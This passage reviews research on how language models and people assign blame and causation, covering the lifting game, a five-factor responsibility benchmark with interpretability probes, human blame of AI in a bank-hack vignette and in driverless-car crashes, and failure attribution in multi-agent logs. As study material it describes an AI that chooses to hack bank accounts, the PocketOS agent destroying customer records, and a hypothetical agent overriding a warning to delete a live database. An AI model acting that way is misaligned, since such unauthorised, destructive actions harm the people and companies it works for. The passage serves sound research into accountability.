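A second experiment in the first paper supports the same conclusion. The researchers asked how large a bonus each contestant should get, instead of how much blame or credit. People's bonuses tracked actual effort almost perfectly (r = 0.98 on failures), so no counterfactual was needed to explain them. GPT-4o's ratings of failed lifts correlated with people's at only 0.20 for blame, but at 0.70 for bonuses. It still based its ratings on force, but force is more closely related to actual effort than to unused strength.

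It is unclear why models favour force. Xiang and colleagues mention that text from the internet may emphasise results over effort, and that models may be able to reason about counterfactuals but not identify them as relevant here. They propose telling the model that the contestants will work together again, which would make each contestant's willingness to try more relevant. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

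In other moral tasks too, models and people can give the same answers for different reasons. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, asked 22 models whether to break a moral rule in a dilemma, then changed one feature of the story. For most models, spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule shifted answers more than any other change. In a survey of 132 people, answers shifted most when the person affected was someone close to the respondent. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the same changes.

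### Five factors and 7,639 questions

Everyone in the lifting game wants the same thing, so it can't test the role of motives. Sarah Wu ran three experiments in which one agent helped or hindered another, and found that a model combining inferred intentions with causation predicted people's responsibility judgments best. The benchmark by Yu and colleagues covers intention and four other factors, most of which also appear in the path model of blame:

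- Intention: the person performed the action deliberately, whatever result they wanted.
- Voluntariness: the person acted freely, without coercion, orders or strong pressure.
- Foreknowledge: the person knew what could happen, or should have foreseen it.
- Controllability: the person had the practical means to prevent the outcome.
- Obligation: the person had a duty to prevent it, for instance as a supervisor.

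Each question asks how responsible one person in a story is, or how much to blame, with the options "no", "low", "medium" and "high". Two experts in social psychology answered 8,800 questions independently, in English and Chinese, and gave the same answer to 86.8% of them. Yu and colleagues kept only those, which left 7,639. This gives each question a single reference answer but removes the most disputed cases. (Whether agreement with people is the right target at all is a separate question.)

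Grok-4.3 did best of the 32 models. It chose the experts' exact answer 58.0% of the time, averaged over responsibility and blame. Its rank correlation, which measures how closely its ordering of the people in a story matched the experts', was 0.627. Several of the other companies' entries were small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, so those companies' strongest models may do better.

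The average model matched the experts on 43.1% of the responsibility questions, only slightly better than the 41% or so it would have matched by always giving the most common answer. On blame, it matched only 39.8% of the answers, but its ordering was closer to the experts' than on responsibility (0.400 against 0.348), which means that models often agree with the experts about who is more to blame but disagree about how much.

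Telling models to reason step by step raised average accuracy from 40.5% to 43.1%, while telling them to consider the five factors by name raised it only to 41.9%. Yu and colleagues also tested a fixed, hand-written rule that received the correct value of every factor. It matched 46.9% of the blame answers and 33.5% of the responsibility answers. HCR-Reasoner's rules did much better on causation, but its developers had used the same rules to check the test cases. Here, a judge with all five factors right would still need to know how to combine them, and the hand-written rule did not combine them well.

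Reasoning seems to have helped more in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), which compares models with people on three responsibility questions about a healthcare vignette. The paper reports that reasoning models' average ratings were statistically indistinguishable from people's on all three. Models without reasoning gave lower ratings on two of them, averaging 3.23 out of 5 on one question where people averaged 3.56. Averages are easier to match than individual verdicts, though, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

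### Command chains and supervisors

Orders complicate these judgments because they divide one decision between several people. In 2012, Mao and Gratch, in *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions*, described responsibility judgments as depending on what each party knew and whether anyone was coerced. Their work is one source for the benchmark's command-chain vignettes, which include a workplace order, a gunman's boss and the artillery strike. The five factors apply to the artillery case like this:

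| Factor | General | Platoon leader | Soldier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intention | Ordered a strike on purpose | Chose building A on purpose | Fired on purpose |
| Voluntariness | Free | Ordered to strike, but free to choose the building | Under orders |
| Foreknowledge | Did not know about the workers | Knew | Knew |
| Controllability | Could have called off the strike | Could have chosen building B | Could perhaps have refused or given a warning |
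| Obligation | Arguably a duty to check | A duty to avoid harming the workers | The same duty, against pressure to obey |

The first three rows follow from the story, but the last two require judgment. All three people acted intentionally, so only the other factors can distinguish them. A model that assigns responsibility to whoever physically did the damage would pick the soldier. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) predicts that people hold the decider more responsible than the person who carries the decision out. But this case has two deciders, because the general decided that there would be a strike and the platoon leader decided where.

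Yu and colleagues report results by type of relationship in an appendix. Grok-4.3's were:

| Type of story | Responsibility: exact match | Responsibility: rank correlation | Blame: exact match | Blame: rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No special relationship | 52% | 0.67 | 61% | 0.76 |
| Supervisor and subordinate | 39% | 0.23 | 46% | 0.48 |
| Command chain | 48% | 0.32 | 62% | About 0.65 |
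| Reddit stories | 67% | – | 60% | – |

Each Reddit story comes with questions about only one person, so there is no ranking to compare. In command chains, Grok-4.3 ranked people fairly well by blame but poorly by responsibility. The other closed models show the same pattern. The experts agreed less often about responsibility in command chains than in stories with no special relationship, but ambiguity is unlikely to explain the whole gap because the benchmark includes only questions on which they agreed.

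All 32 models did badly at judging the responsibility of supervisors and the people they supervise, such as a parent and child or an adviser and student. Answering "high" every time would have matched the experts on about 60% of these questions. The best model, GPT-5 mini, matched them on 52%, so it must have given lower ratings to some people the experts rated "high". The published figures don't show whether these people were mostly supervisors. If they were, the models would be underweighting duty, much as the lifting models underweighted unused strength. The low rank correlations are weaker evidence, because each story has only two people, whose order can only be right, reversed or tied.

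### When the outcome changes the intention

Judgments of intention can depend on how bad the outcome was. In the *Knobe effect*, people call a harmful side effect more intentional than a helpful one, even when the person who caused it in both cases knew about it and didn't care. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested open models on 80 such stories, asking them to rate intention from 0 to 10. Harmful effects scored higher than helpful ones by 1.60 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.67 for Mistral-7B and 3.83 for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 3.15 for 22 people in an earlier study. Before fine-tuning, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, none of the three models had a gap above 0.51.

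Blame in an incident report is supposed to depend partly on intention. If a model infers intention partly from the damage, it counts the damage twice. A model is more likely to make this error when asked whether the PocketOS agent intentionally destroyed customer records than when asked whether it intentionally sent the deletion command.

Raimondi and colleagues ran each story through both the tuned model and its earlier, un-tuned version, then replaced the tuned model's internal state at one layer with the earlier version's. With the best choice of layer, the gap fell to between 0 and 0.03. They describe this as surgical, but the swap discards everything the tuned model had computed up to that layer. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, also fell from 56% to 46%, close to its score of 43% before tuning. The method may therefore be undoing much of the fine-tuning along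 with the bias.

### Reading and changing a model's internal state

Yu and colleagues looked inside models as well, to see whether they represent the five factors and use them. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, for every word or piece of a word. The researchers recorded the hidden state z at the moment when the model was about to write its rating. They then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

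$$p(\text{factor present}) = \sigma(w \cdot z + b)$$

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers trained a separate probe for each factor and layer. For the vignettes, they tested each probe on a type of scenario absent from its training data, such as a drowning for a probe trained on offices and traffic accidents.

The probes detected intention and obligation best, with nearly 90% accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen models, compared with 50% for guessing. Foreknowledge was harder to detect. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 50%, so the training procedure alone does not explain the results. In the three larger models, the probes also mostly beat a classifier that saw only letter patterns in the story. They did so less consistently in the two smallest models, where some of the accuracy may come from wording.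 Averaged over the five models, accuracy was already 73.8% at the end of the question, before the model had written any reasoning, and was 71.1% just before the rating.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test for use, the researchers changed the hidden state h and checked whether the rating moved:

$$\tilde{h} = h \pm \alpha v$$

The direction v comes from the probe's weights, after removing what they share with the probes for the other factors, and α sets the size of the push. Since every story ends badly, a push towards "had a duty to prevent this" should raise the rating, and a push the other way should lower it. The researchers compared the result with the unedited model, with a random push of the same size, and with a push taken from a shuffled-label probe. A factor passed only if the rating moved the predicted way on significantly more than half of the questions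 in all three comparisons. (The significance test treats questions about the same story as independent, which makes it somewhat too generous.)

Intention and obligation passed in all five models, for both responsibility and blame, at layers 60% and 80% of the way through. Early layers and the final layer had much less effect. Foreknowledge passed for both judgments in the Llama models, but only for responsibility in the Qwen models. That is odd, because lack of knowledge usually reduces blame more than responsibility. Controllability passed least often.

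Intention and obligation probably stood out partly because their probes were the most accurate, so the push was better aimed. These two factors may also be easier to pick up from the stories. A duty usually comes with a role, such as parent or supervisor, and a deliberate act is usually described as deliberate. Judging foreknowledge requires keeping track of who knew what, and judging controllability requires working out what else the person could have done. Controllability is also the closest of the five factors to the counterfactual effort that most models neglected in the lifting game. The two studies used mostly different models and very different tasks, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

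### From small models to large ones

The five probed models have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The results show that even models this small can represent duty and intention in a form that affects their ratings. The method requires access to a model's hidden states, which outside researchers don't have for a closed model like Grok-4.3.

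A model can pass these tests and still judge responsibility poorly. Llama-3.2-1B passed the tests for intention and obligation, yet it matched the experts on only about 14% of responsibility questions, fewer than random guessing would. Whatever the model represents about duty, it doesn't use that information to produce sensible ratings. For the same reason, larger models' closer agreement with the experts could come from representing the factors better, combining them better, or both.

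Across 23 open models, agreement with the experts rose steadily with the number of parameters. Newer training also helped among models of about the same size. Three successive generations of Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters went from 37.8% to 42.3% to 48.4% on responsibility.

Raimondi and colleagues measured the Knobe effect in three sizes of the tuned Gemma-2 model, a rare direct comparison within one family. The gap was 3.08 points in the model with 2 billion parameters, 3.83 in the one with 9 billion and 6.07 in the one with 27 billion. The bias had the same direction in the smallest and largest models, but was about half as large in the smallest. A larger model may also spread a factor over many layers or represent it in a way that a linear probe misses. An obvious next step would be to run the same probes on the open models that Yu and colleagues questioned, which have as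 many as 120 billion parameters.

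## How blame shifts when one of the parties is a machine

In the lifting game and the command-chain stories, language models judged people. In an AI incident, at least one party is a machine, and a judge may hold it to a different standard. Researchers have studied how people judge machines much more than how models do, so the human results serve as the baseline.

### A bank hack by a user and an AI

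Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave people in the UK and the US a vignette in which a user, Henry Brown, asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly". The AI decides on its own that the most efficient way is to break into bank accounts, and does so. The bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Participants rated Henry and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how far each caused the outcome, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen it. They also estimated how likely the outcome would have been without each party's contribution, a graded version of the but-for test.

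The 50 participants in the first study rated the AI higher than Henry on both causation (80.4 against 42.2) and blame (78.4 against 45.0). About a quarter of their written explanations mentioned intent or foreseeability, and a fifth mentioned autonomy.

The second study varied how much the AI decided. In one version, Henry tells the AI to get the money by infiltrating bank accounts, so he sets both the goal and the means. In another, he sets only the goal, as before. In the third, he only talks about his hopes for a political campaign, and the AI decides it should accumulate money and hacks the bank to get it. The table gives the average causality ratings from this study and from two later ones, which swapped the roles or added the AI's developer.

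| What happened | Henry | The AI | The developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Henry ordered the hack | 82.0 | 62.2 | – |
| Henry asked for money; the AI chose to hack | 50.9 | 79.5 | – |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hack | 48.0 | 78.1 | – |
| The AI ordered the hack; Henry carried it out | 84.4 | 56.3 | – |
| The AI asked for money; Henry chose to hack | 92.7 | 27.4 | – |
| Henry ordered the hack; the developer had ignored a warning | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
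| Henry asked for money; the developer had tested too little | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |

When Henry specified the hack, the order reversed, and people rated him as more causal than the AI (82.0 against 62.2). When he didn't specify it, whether he had set the goal made almost no difference: his rating was 50.9 when he had asked for money and 48.0 when he had only talked about his plans. People seem to care much more about who chose the illegal means than about who chose the goal.

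Carro and Lagnado attribute the reversal to autonomy, since an AI that follows a specific order decides less for itself. But the version in which Henry orders the hack also calls him "a malicious user" and gives him a criminal intention, and either difference could have raised his rating.

### The same act by a person and by an AI

Swapping the roles gives better evidence about autonomy because it compares a person and an AI carrying out the same order. A person who hacked the bank on an AI's instructions was rated 84.4 for causality and 87.1 for blame, while an AI that did so on a person's instructions was rated 62.2 and 47.5. People apparently see following orders as a better excuse for an AI than for a person, perhaps because they think a person could have refused.

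The vignettes don't specify whether the AI could have refused. Developers train many commercial models to refuse requests like Henry's, so an AI that robs a bank on request has a weaker excuse than a soldier under orders. Its compliance also looks like a failed safeguard, which suggests that the developer is partly responsible.

When the party that carried out the hack had also chosen it, people rated that party as the main cause, whether it was Henry or the AI. They still rated Henry higher, at 92.7 against 79.5 for the AI. In the swapped stories, though, the AI wants the money for "its own political campaign", which is strange enough that some participants may not have taken it seriously as a party with plans.

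### Adding a developer and splitting the AI

The fourth study added the company that built the AI. In the version where Henry orders the hack, the developer's own tests had shown that the system could identify banking infrastructure and suggest attacks, but the developer released it to beat its competitors. In the version where the AI chooses the means, the developer had not tested the system enough to meet current technical standards. The developer was furthest from the hack, but its causality rating was about 80 in both versions. It also got the most blame in the version where the AI chooses the means (82.2, against 68.5 for the AI and 36.4 for Henry).

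When Henry had set only the goal, adding the developer lowered his causality rating from 50.9 to 38.1. The AI's rating fell from 79.5 to 73.3, which was not a significant change. Carro and Lagnado conclude that a new human party affects judgments of the other humans but not of the AI. That goes somewhat beyond the data, because they found no significant difference between the two drops when they compared them directly. The drop in Henry's rating is still notable because it occurred even though the new vignette gave him an extra fault. He had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, although the developer expected users to watch it continuously.

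In the version where Henry orders the hack, including the developer in the story unexpectedly raised participants' but-for estimate, the likelihood of the losses without Henry, from about 24 to 59 out of 100. They may have thought that somebody else would have misused such a system sooner or later. Yet Henry's causality rating barely changed, from 82.0 to 85.7. A model relying on the but-for test would have lowered that rating, much as Gemini 2.0 Flash did not count Billy as a cause when a colleague would have set off the motion detector anyway.

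The fifth study split the AI into a language model, which interpreted Henry's request and planned the steps, and an agentic tool, which had the access and carried them out. When Henry had set only the goal, people gave the tool 78.4 for causality, the model 68.7 and Henry 25.0. Henry's rating was half what it had been with an undivided AI, although he had done the same thing. (The paper reports the AI's rating as falling too, from 79.5 to 68.7, but 68.7 is the language model's rating alone. The average for the two parts is 73.5.) When Henry had ordered the hack, splitting the AI made little difference.

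An investigator can therefore change how people judge the user by describing the machine in more detail. The PocketOS agent also consisted of a model and a tool from two companies. If these ratings carried over, readers who learned that would blame Cursor slightly more than Claude, and whoever set the task far less than either. They might be less lenient towards PocketOS itself, because it left a powerful token in a file and Henry did nothing comparable.

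Carro and Lagnado also present their results as evidence against the responsibility gap, since people still held humans responsible for what an autonomous AI did. But the gap is a claim about who deserves blame, and people's readiness to blame someone doesn't show that anyone deserves it. In the moral crumple zone, for example, people blame someone who may not deserve it.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on driverless cars

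In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the most direct tests of language models. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 news reports of crashes that differed in whether a person or a machine was driving, and treated each new chat session as a separate participant. They collected the answers between July and November 2023, so the results describe models that are now several generations old.

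The first study repeated a Chinese experiment by Liu and Du, in which a person and an automated system share control of a car and one of them causes a crash that kills a pedestrian. The second used four American scenarios in which the driver was unlucky, for instance because a tree fell. The third used a new scenario, which could not have been in the models' training data. In it, a supermarket's vehicle goes out of control after swerving to avoid another vehicle that suddenly changes lanes, and it kills a pedestrian on the sidewalk.

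The first and third studies asked for blame on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Study and judge | Machine and its manufacturer | Human driver | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First: people, in Liu and Du's data | 7.92 | 7.42 | 0.50 |
| First: GPT-4 | 9.01 | 8.30 | 0.71 |
| Third: people | 6.73 | 5.24 | 1.49 |
| Third: GPT-4 | 6.72 | 3.80 | 2.92 |
| Third: GPT-3.5 | 6.38 | 5.35 | 1.03 |

GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference in the first study. In the third, both models blamed the machine more than the human driver, and GPT-4's gap was about twice as large as people's. GPT-4 and people blamed the machine almost equally, so the larger gap comes from GPT-4 blaming the unlucky human driver less than people did.

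The second study gave a different result for responsibility. GPT-4 rated the driverless car's action as slightly more harmful and less morally right than the human driver's, by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it rated the car less responsible in two of the four scenarios, and GPT-3.5 did so in all four. The Americans in the original experiment had judged the car more responsible. The models' explanations included the claims that a car has no intentions or consciousness and that its developers and operators should share the responsibility.

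The wording of the questions probably accounts for some of this reversal. In the first and third studies, the human condition asked about "the driver", while the machine condition asked about "the automated driving system and its manufacturer". The machine condition therefore covered two parties, one of them a company that could have designed the car better. The second study asked about the car alone, and the models gave it less responsibility. Chu and colleagues suggest that naming the system and its manufacturer together left the models no reason to divide responsibility between them. The question also changed from blame or causation to responsibility in general, so the studies can't show how much of the reversal is due to the manufacturer.

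A hundred sessions with one model show how consistently it answers, but they are not a hundred independent opinions. GPT-4's ratings also varied much less than people's, which makes its standardised effects look very large. The raw gaps in the table are a fairer comparison.

It is unclear why the models blame the machine more. Earlier researchers had suggested that people do so because machine-caused harm upsets them more, or because they see a machine's actions as more intentional. The second explanation doesn't fit GPT-4, which rated the driverless car's actions as less intentional. People in the third study blamed the machine more without reporting stronger negative feelings, so the first explanation doesn't fit them.

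### When people blame the machine more, and when they don't

Whether GPT-4's pattern is human-like depends on which human experiment it is compared with. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) used stories that each had one driver, either a person or a machine, who made a mistake and crashed. Participants blamed the machine more than the person for the same mistakes.

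*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine et al., 2020) reports nearly the opposite result. The cars in the study have a main driver and a second driver who monitors the first and can intervene. If the main driver is on a safe course and the second swerves into a pedestrian, only the second has made a mistake. People blamed that driver heavily, with no reliable difference between human and machine. If the main driver heads for a pedestrian and the second fails to intervene, both have made a mistake, and people blamed the human more.

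An earlier version of the paper, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, gives the average ratings, which combine blame and causation. These are for crashes that every driver in the car failed to prevent:

| Who was driving | Human | Machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human, with a machine monitoring | 77.7 | 53.4 |
| Machine, with a human monitoring | 72.7 | 57.2 |
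| Machine, with another machine monitoring | – | About 68 for each |
| Human alone | 75.7 | – |
| Machine alone | – | 75.6 |

The machine's rating drops when a human shares control, even though the machine does the same thing. The human's rating was about 17 points higher than the machine's in the first two studies, but only 2.6 points higher in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans who read realistic newspaper articles.

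The number of drivers explains much of the disagreement with Franklin and colleagues, but not all of it. In the last two rows of the table, a person and a machine are each driving alone, and their ratings are practically equal. The remaining disagreement may arise because these crashes involved a simple mistake, while Franklin's stories also covered complicated and unfamiliar situations. For simple situations, the difference between human and machine was inconclusive in Franklin's second study, although the first study had found a difference.

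Blame may depend more on who broke a rule than on who was driving. In *Who's to Blame*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) tested vignettes about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a person and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever party had violated a norm, and the effect was the same for the person and the machine. The more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. Neither party in these vignettes supervised the other. A human in a shared car, however, has a duty to watch the machine or to drive properly, and people may be reacting to that duty when they assign blame.

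Blame also depends on how much the person judging knows about the incident. *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) described a crash between a taxi and another car without saying exactly what went wrong. The 2,647 participants gave a self-driving taxi more blame than a human taxi driver (64.0 against 59.8). The difference was no longer significant after they learned whether the driver had intended the crash, wanted it, could have foreseen it, could have prevented it and had tried to. The initial gap may reflect what people assume about machines when a report leaves out the details.

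Even when people had all the details, they blamed the self-driving taxi's company far more than the human driver's company (68.4 versus 34.8). This makes the wording in Chu's studies more of a concern, because people may want to blame the manufacturer in its own right. However, Awad and Levine got similar ratings whether they asked about the car or the company. Neither experiment asked about the car and the company as a pair.

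Outside driving, too, people often blame the human who works with an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants in which a team made a harmful mistake and it was unclear who was responsible. Participants held a human more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined themselves in the team. The paper attributes this to people seeing AI as too constrained to be a plausible moral agent. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), mock jurors were also reluctant to blame the AI system, and only about a quarter of responses assigned it any fault.

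People shift blame towards the human in crashes where both drivers made a mistake. The PocketOS deletion resembles those crashes because several parties failed to prevent it. Chu's scenarios involve one mistake or none, so they don't show whether a language model would also shift blame towards the human.

### Is it a bias to blame the machine more?

Chu and colleagues call the asymmetry a bias but leave open whether it is justified. The argument that it is unfair is simplest in their third study, where another vehicle's sudden lane change set off the crash. The person and the machine reacted to it in the same way, with the same result. If a judge blames one more than the other, something other than their conduct must explain the difference.

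People may blame a machine more than a person because the person's limits are an excuse. A driver has a fraction of a second to react, while engineers can prepare a machine for sudden swerves years in advance. The path model of blame treats this as a difference in capacity, which would justify blaming the machine more without any double standard. If people were adjusting for capacity, they should blame machines more in situations that need fast calculation and less in unfamiliar ones, where human judgment is an advantage. But Franklin and colleagues found that participants blamed machines more in both. Participants also thought the machine was more likely than the human to make a mistake, so they were not blaming it for falling short of high expectations.

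Franklin and colleagues think people may demand more of machines before letting them drive. This could be reasonable, because a software fault, unlike a driver's lapse, can recur in every car that runs the same software, and the company can correct all of them at once. Chu and colleagues add that harsh judgments may reflect sensible caution about an unfamiliar technology, or put useful pressure on its makers to improve it.

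These arguments support harsher blame but not a higher causality rating, because a stricter standard doesn't change how much the swerve contributed to the death. In the third study, though, GPT-4 also rated the machine and its manufacturer as more causal (7.89 against 6.45), as people did by a smaller margin (6.82 against 6.08). The best defence of those ratings is that the machine and manufacturer together did contribute more, since the manufacturer designed the system and the machine drove. That defence depends on the wording of the question, so a fair test would have to ask about the machine and the manufacturer separately.

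Awad and Levine worry about the opposite error, that juries will let manufacturers off when a human also made a mistake. Companies would then have too little reason to improve their cars. They point out that before the 1960s, American carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to people inside a crashed car because courts blamed the driver. Carmakers designed cars to protect their occupants only after regulation forced them to.

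Blaming the human can also be unjust. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* notes that long periods of supervising a machine make people less able to take over quickly. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that the state should condemn a driver only if it could realistically expect that person to foresee and prevent the danger, because an official finding of guilt has to be true. A language model that copied typical human judgments of shared control would also be prone to blaming the human unjustly.

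### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have varied the developer, the deployer, the operator and the AI agent separately and asked language models to judge the result. Chu's scenarios vary only the driver, and two of the three studies treat the machine and its maker as one party. Carro and Lagnado separate the user, the AI and the developer, but they tested people, and their stories have no deployer. Leaving out the deployer is a serious omission for incidents like PocketOS, where much of the argument is about what the deployer could have done.

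Existing results point to different predictions about how models would judge the bank hack. The older models that Xiang and colleagues tested on failed lifts mostly judged contestants by the force they actually exerted. A model that judged the hack in the same way would rate the AI as the main cause even when Henry had ordered it, so its ratings would not reverse as people's do. But the models in Chu's second study rated the car as less responsible because it had no intentions. Applying the same reasoning to the hack would shift responsibility from the AI towards Henry and the developer.

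Giving Carro and Lagnado's vignettes to current models would be an easy way to find out. A good test would remove the word "malicious", add a deployer with its own choices, and ask about every party in the same words. It would also leave the AI unnamed at first, since a model might judge its own maker differently from a competitor.

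## Finding the agent and step at fault in a full log

Most of the experiments so far tested a model's answer only against what people said about the same story. A log of a failed run allows a stronger test, because an investigator can change one step, run the system again and see whether the failure still happens. In *failure attribution*, a model reads the log of a task that a team of AI agents got wrong, then names the agent and step at fault.

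Research on this problem largely starts from Who&When, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human experts labelled each run with the agent and step at fault. Some of the systems are hand-crafted with a fixed set of agents, while in the others, software assembled a team for each task.

### The decisive error

Zhang and colleagues define the fault counterfactually. Call the failed run τ, and let Z be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds. Now replace what agent i did at step t with a correct action and let the run continue from there, which gives a new run τ̃. The original action was a *decisive error* if the new run succeeds:

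$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad Z(\tau) = 1 \ \text{and} \ Z(\tilde{\tau}^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

A run may contain several decisive errors, so the definition selects the earliest:

$$(i^*, t^*) = \underset{(i,t):\,\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=1}{\arg\min}\; t$$

This is the but-for test with two restrictions. Only mistakes count, which excludes sound steps that the failure also depended on, and only the first mistake gets the label. Choosing the first is a convention, because when a failure depended on several mistakes, the first is no more a cause than the last. The convention is useful for debugging, since later agents often go wrong only by trusting an earlier mistake.

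Suppose a company asks a team of agents to delete the test copy of its customer database. The test copy is on volume A and the live database is on volume B.

| Step | Agent | What it did | What a correct action would have changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Planner | Told the others to find, confirm and delete the test copy | Nothing; the step was sound |
| 2 | Researcher | Listed volumes A and B | Nothing; the step was sound |
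| 3 | Researcher | Assumed B was the test copy because it was smaller | The team deletes A, and the live data survives |
| 4 | Checker | Approved B without looking for live connections, which was its job | The Checker rejects B, and the live data survives |
| 5 | Executor | Overrode a warning that B was in use and deleted it | The Executor stops, and the live data survives |
| 6 | Planner | Reported that the test copy was gone | Nothing; the data was already lost |

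The wrong assumption, the missed check and the reckless deletion could each be called the cause. If "failure" means losing the live data, all three are decisive errors, and under the definition the fault lies with the Researcher at step 3. If it means not completing the task, step 5 may not be a decisive error, because the test copy would still not be deleted if the Executor had stopped.

Under this definition, as under the but-for test, nobody is at fault when another cause would have produced the failure anyway, for instance if a second team was about to wipe volume B because of an unrelated mistake.

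In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look instead for the point where failure became inevitable. They treat a mistake as recoverable while some later agent still has the job of catching it. If that agent misses it, the missed check is the step at fault. In the example, this rule selects step 4 and the Checker. But their formula for the rule doesn't include agents' jobs. It selects the first step after which every possible continuation fails. Read literally, it selects the Executor, who could still have heeded the warning until step 5.

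So three reasonable-looking rules blame three different agents for the same six steps. A model's benchmark accuracy partly measures whether it happens to apply the same rule as the labellers.

### Three ways of reading a log

Zhang and colleagues tested three methods, which later researchers have used as baselines.

In the *all-at-once* method, the model reads the task and the whole log, then names an agent and a step, all in one call. Seeing how the run ended helps, but in a long log the deletion at step 5 is much easier to notice than the assumption at step 3.

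In the *step-by-step* method, the model reads the log from the beginning, decides after each step whether an error has occurred, and stops when it first finds one. It has to judge step 3 before seeing any consequences, when "B is smaller, so it's the test copy" may look fine. The risk of a false alarm also grows with each step. If the model wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, its chance of reaching an error at step 20 without a false alarm is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%.

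In *binary search*, the model picks the half of the log that it thinks contains the error, discards the other half and repeats. It can't undo an early mistake. In the example, the most obvious evidence is in steps 4 to 6, and a model that picks that half can no longer identify step 3. Even a model that chooses correctly 80% of the time would get five choices in a row right only 33% of the time.

The costs differ a lot on long logs. These figures are for a log of 32 steps, assuming that each round of binary search shows the model only the part still under suspicion:

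| Method | Calls to the model | Steps read in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All at once | 1 | 32 |
| Step by step | Up to 32 | Up to 528 |
| Binary search | 5 | 62 |

The highest accuracy on Who&When was 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for developers, cites these figures when it advises keeping humans involved in failure attribution.

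Reading the log step by step gave the best step accuracy on Who&When. On Chen and colleagues' newer benchmark, reading the whole log at once did best, with 28.1% of steps correct, against 16.7% for step-by-step reading and 12.9% for binary search. Chen and colleagues suggest that their longer logs overload the model when it has to reread a growing record.

### What the full record adds

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote, but leave out its instructions, the exact messages it could see and the material that the system inserted into its prompt. In the example, the Researcher may have taken the claim that B was the test copy from a tool's output, in which case the error isn't the Researcher's. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of Who&When's failures from such logs.

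The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failed runs from three systems. For each run, it records every agent's inputs and outputs and the system's design, and it supplies a working copy of the system for experiments. The best method that didn't use the working copy let a model move around the trace and look things up as needed. It named the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. When the researchers removed the inputs and design information, its step accuracy fell from 30% to 17%, while its agent accuracy fell proportionally less, from 66% to 54%. An agent's role often suggests who went wrong, but finding the exact step depends on knowing what that agent could see.

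Mistakes near the start of a run were the hardest to find in one of the systems, Magentic-One, where a central planner directs a fixed set of specialist agents. The model found the right step for 8% of failures that began in the first third of the run, compared with 52% of those that began in the last third. Most of Magentic-One's failures begin early. A planner's bad decision may cause no visible trouble until another agent acts on it many steps later.

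With the working copy, the model could also check a suspect step by rerunning the system from that point. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% when the model had been given the correct answer to the original task, but barely changed agent accuracy. Without the correct answer, step accuracy with reruns was 27.6%.

Three points is a small gain from what ought to be the decisive experiment. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that a counterfactual has to be run, not just imagined. But a single rerun is weak evidence, because language models vary from one run to the next and the task might have succeeded the second time anyway. A fair test compares many corrected reruns with many uncorrected ones. If 9 of 10 corrected runs succeed and only 4 of 10 uncorrected runs do, the error raised the risk of failure by about 50 percentage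 points. Whether an error is decisive then becomes a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no question, like the added-risk measure that Qi, Schölkopf and Jin use for blameworthiness.

### Causal graphs and small trained models

Other researchers have tried to get more out of the log without rerunning anything. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, present a method called CHIEF that turns the log into a map of what depended on what:

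1. A language model divides the run into subtasks and records what each agent observed, thought, did and got back. It then links steps where one used another's output.
2. For each subtask, the model writes down what success would have required. It checks the subtasks from last to first, then narrows the search to suspect agents and steps.
3. For each suspect step, it asks whether the error started there or came from further back. It clears any error that the agents later corrected.

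In the database example, CHIEF should trace the deletion back through the Checker's approval to step 3, where an agent working from a correct list of volumes first made a false claim about one of them. Step 3 is also the step at fault under the decisive-error definition.

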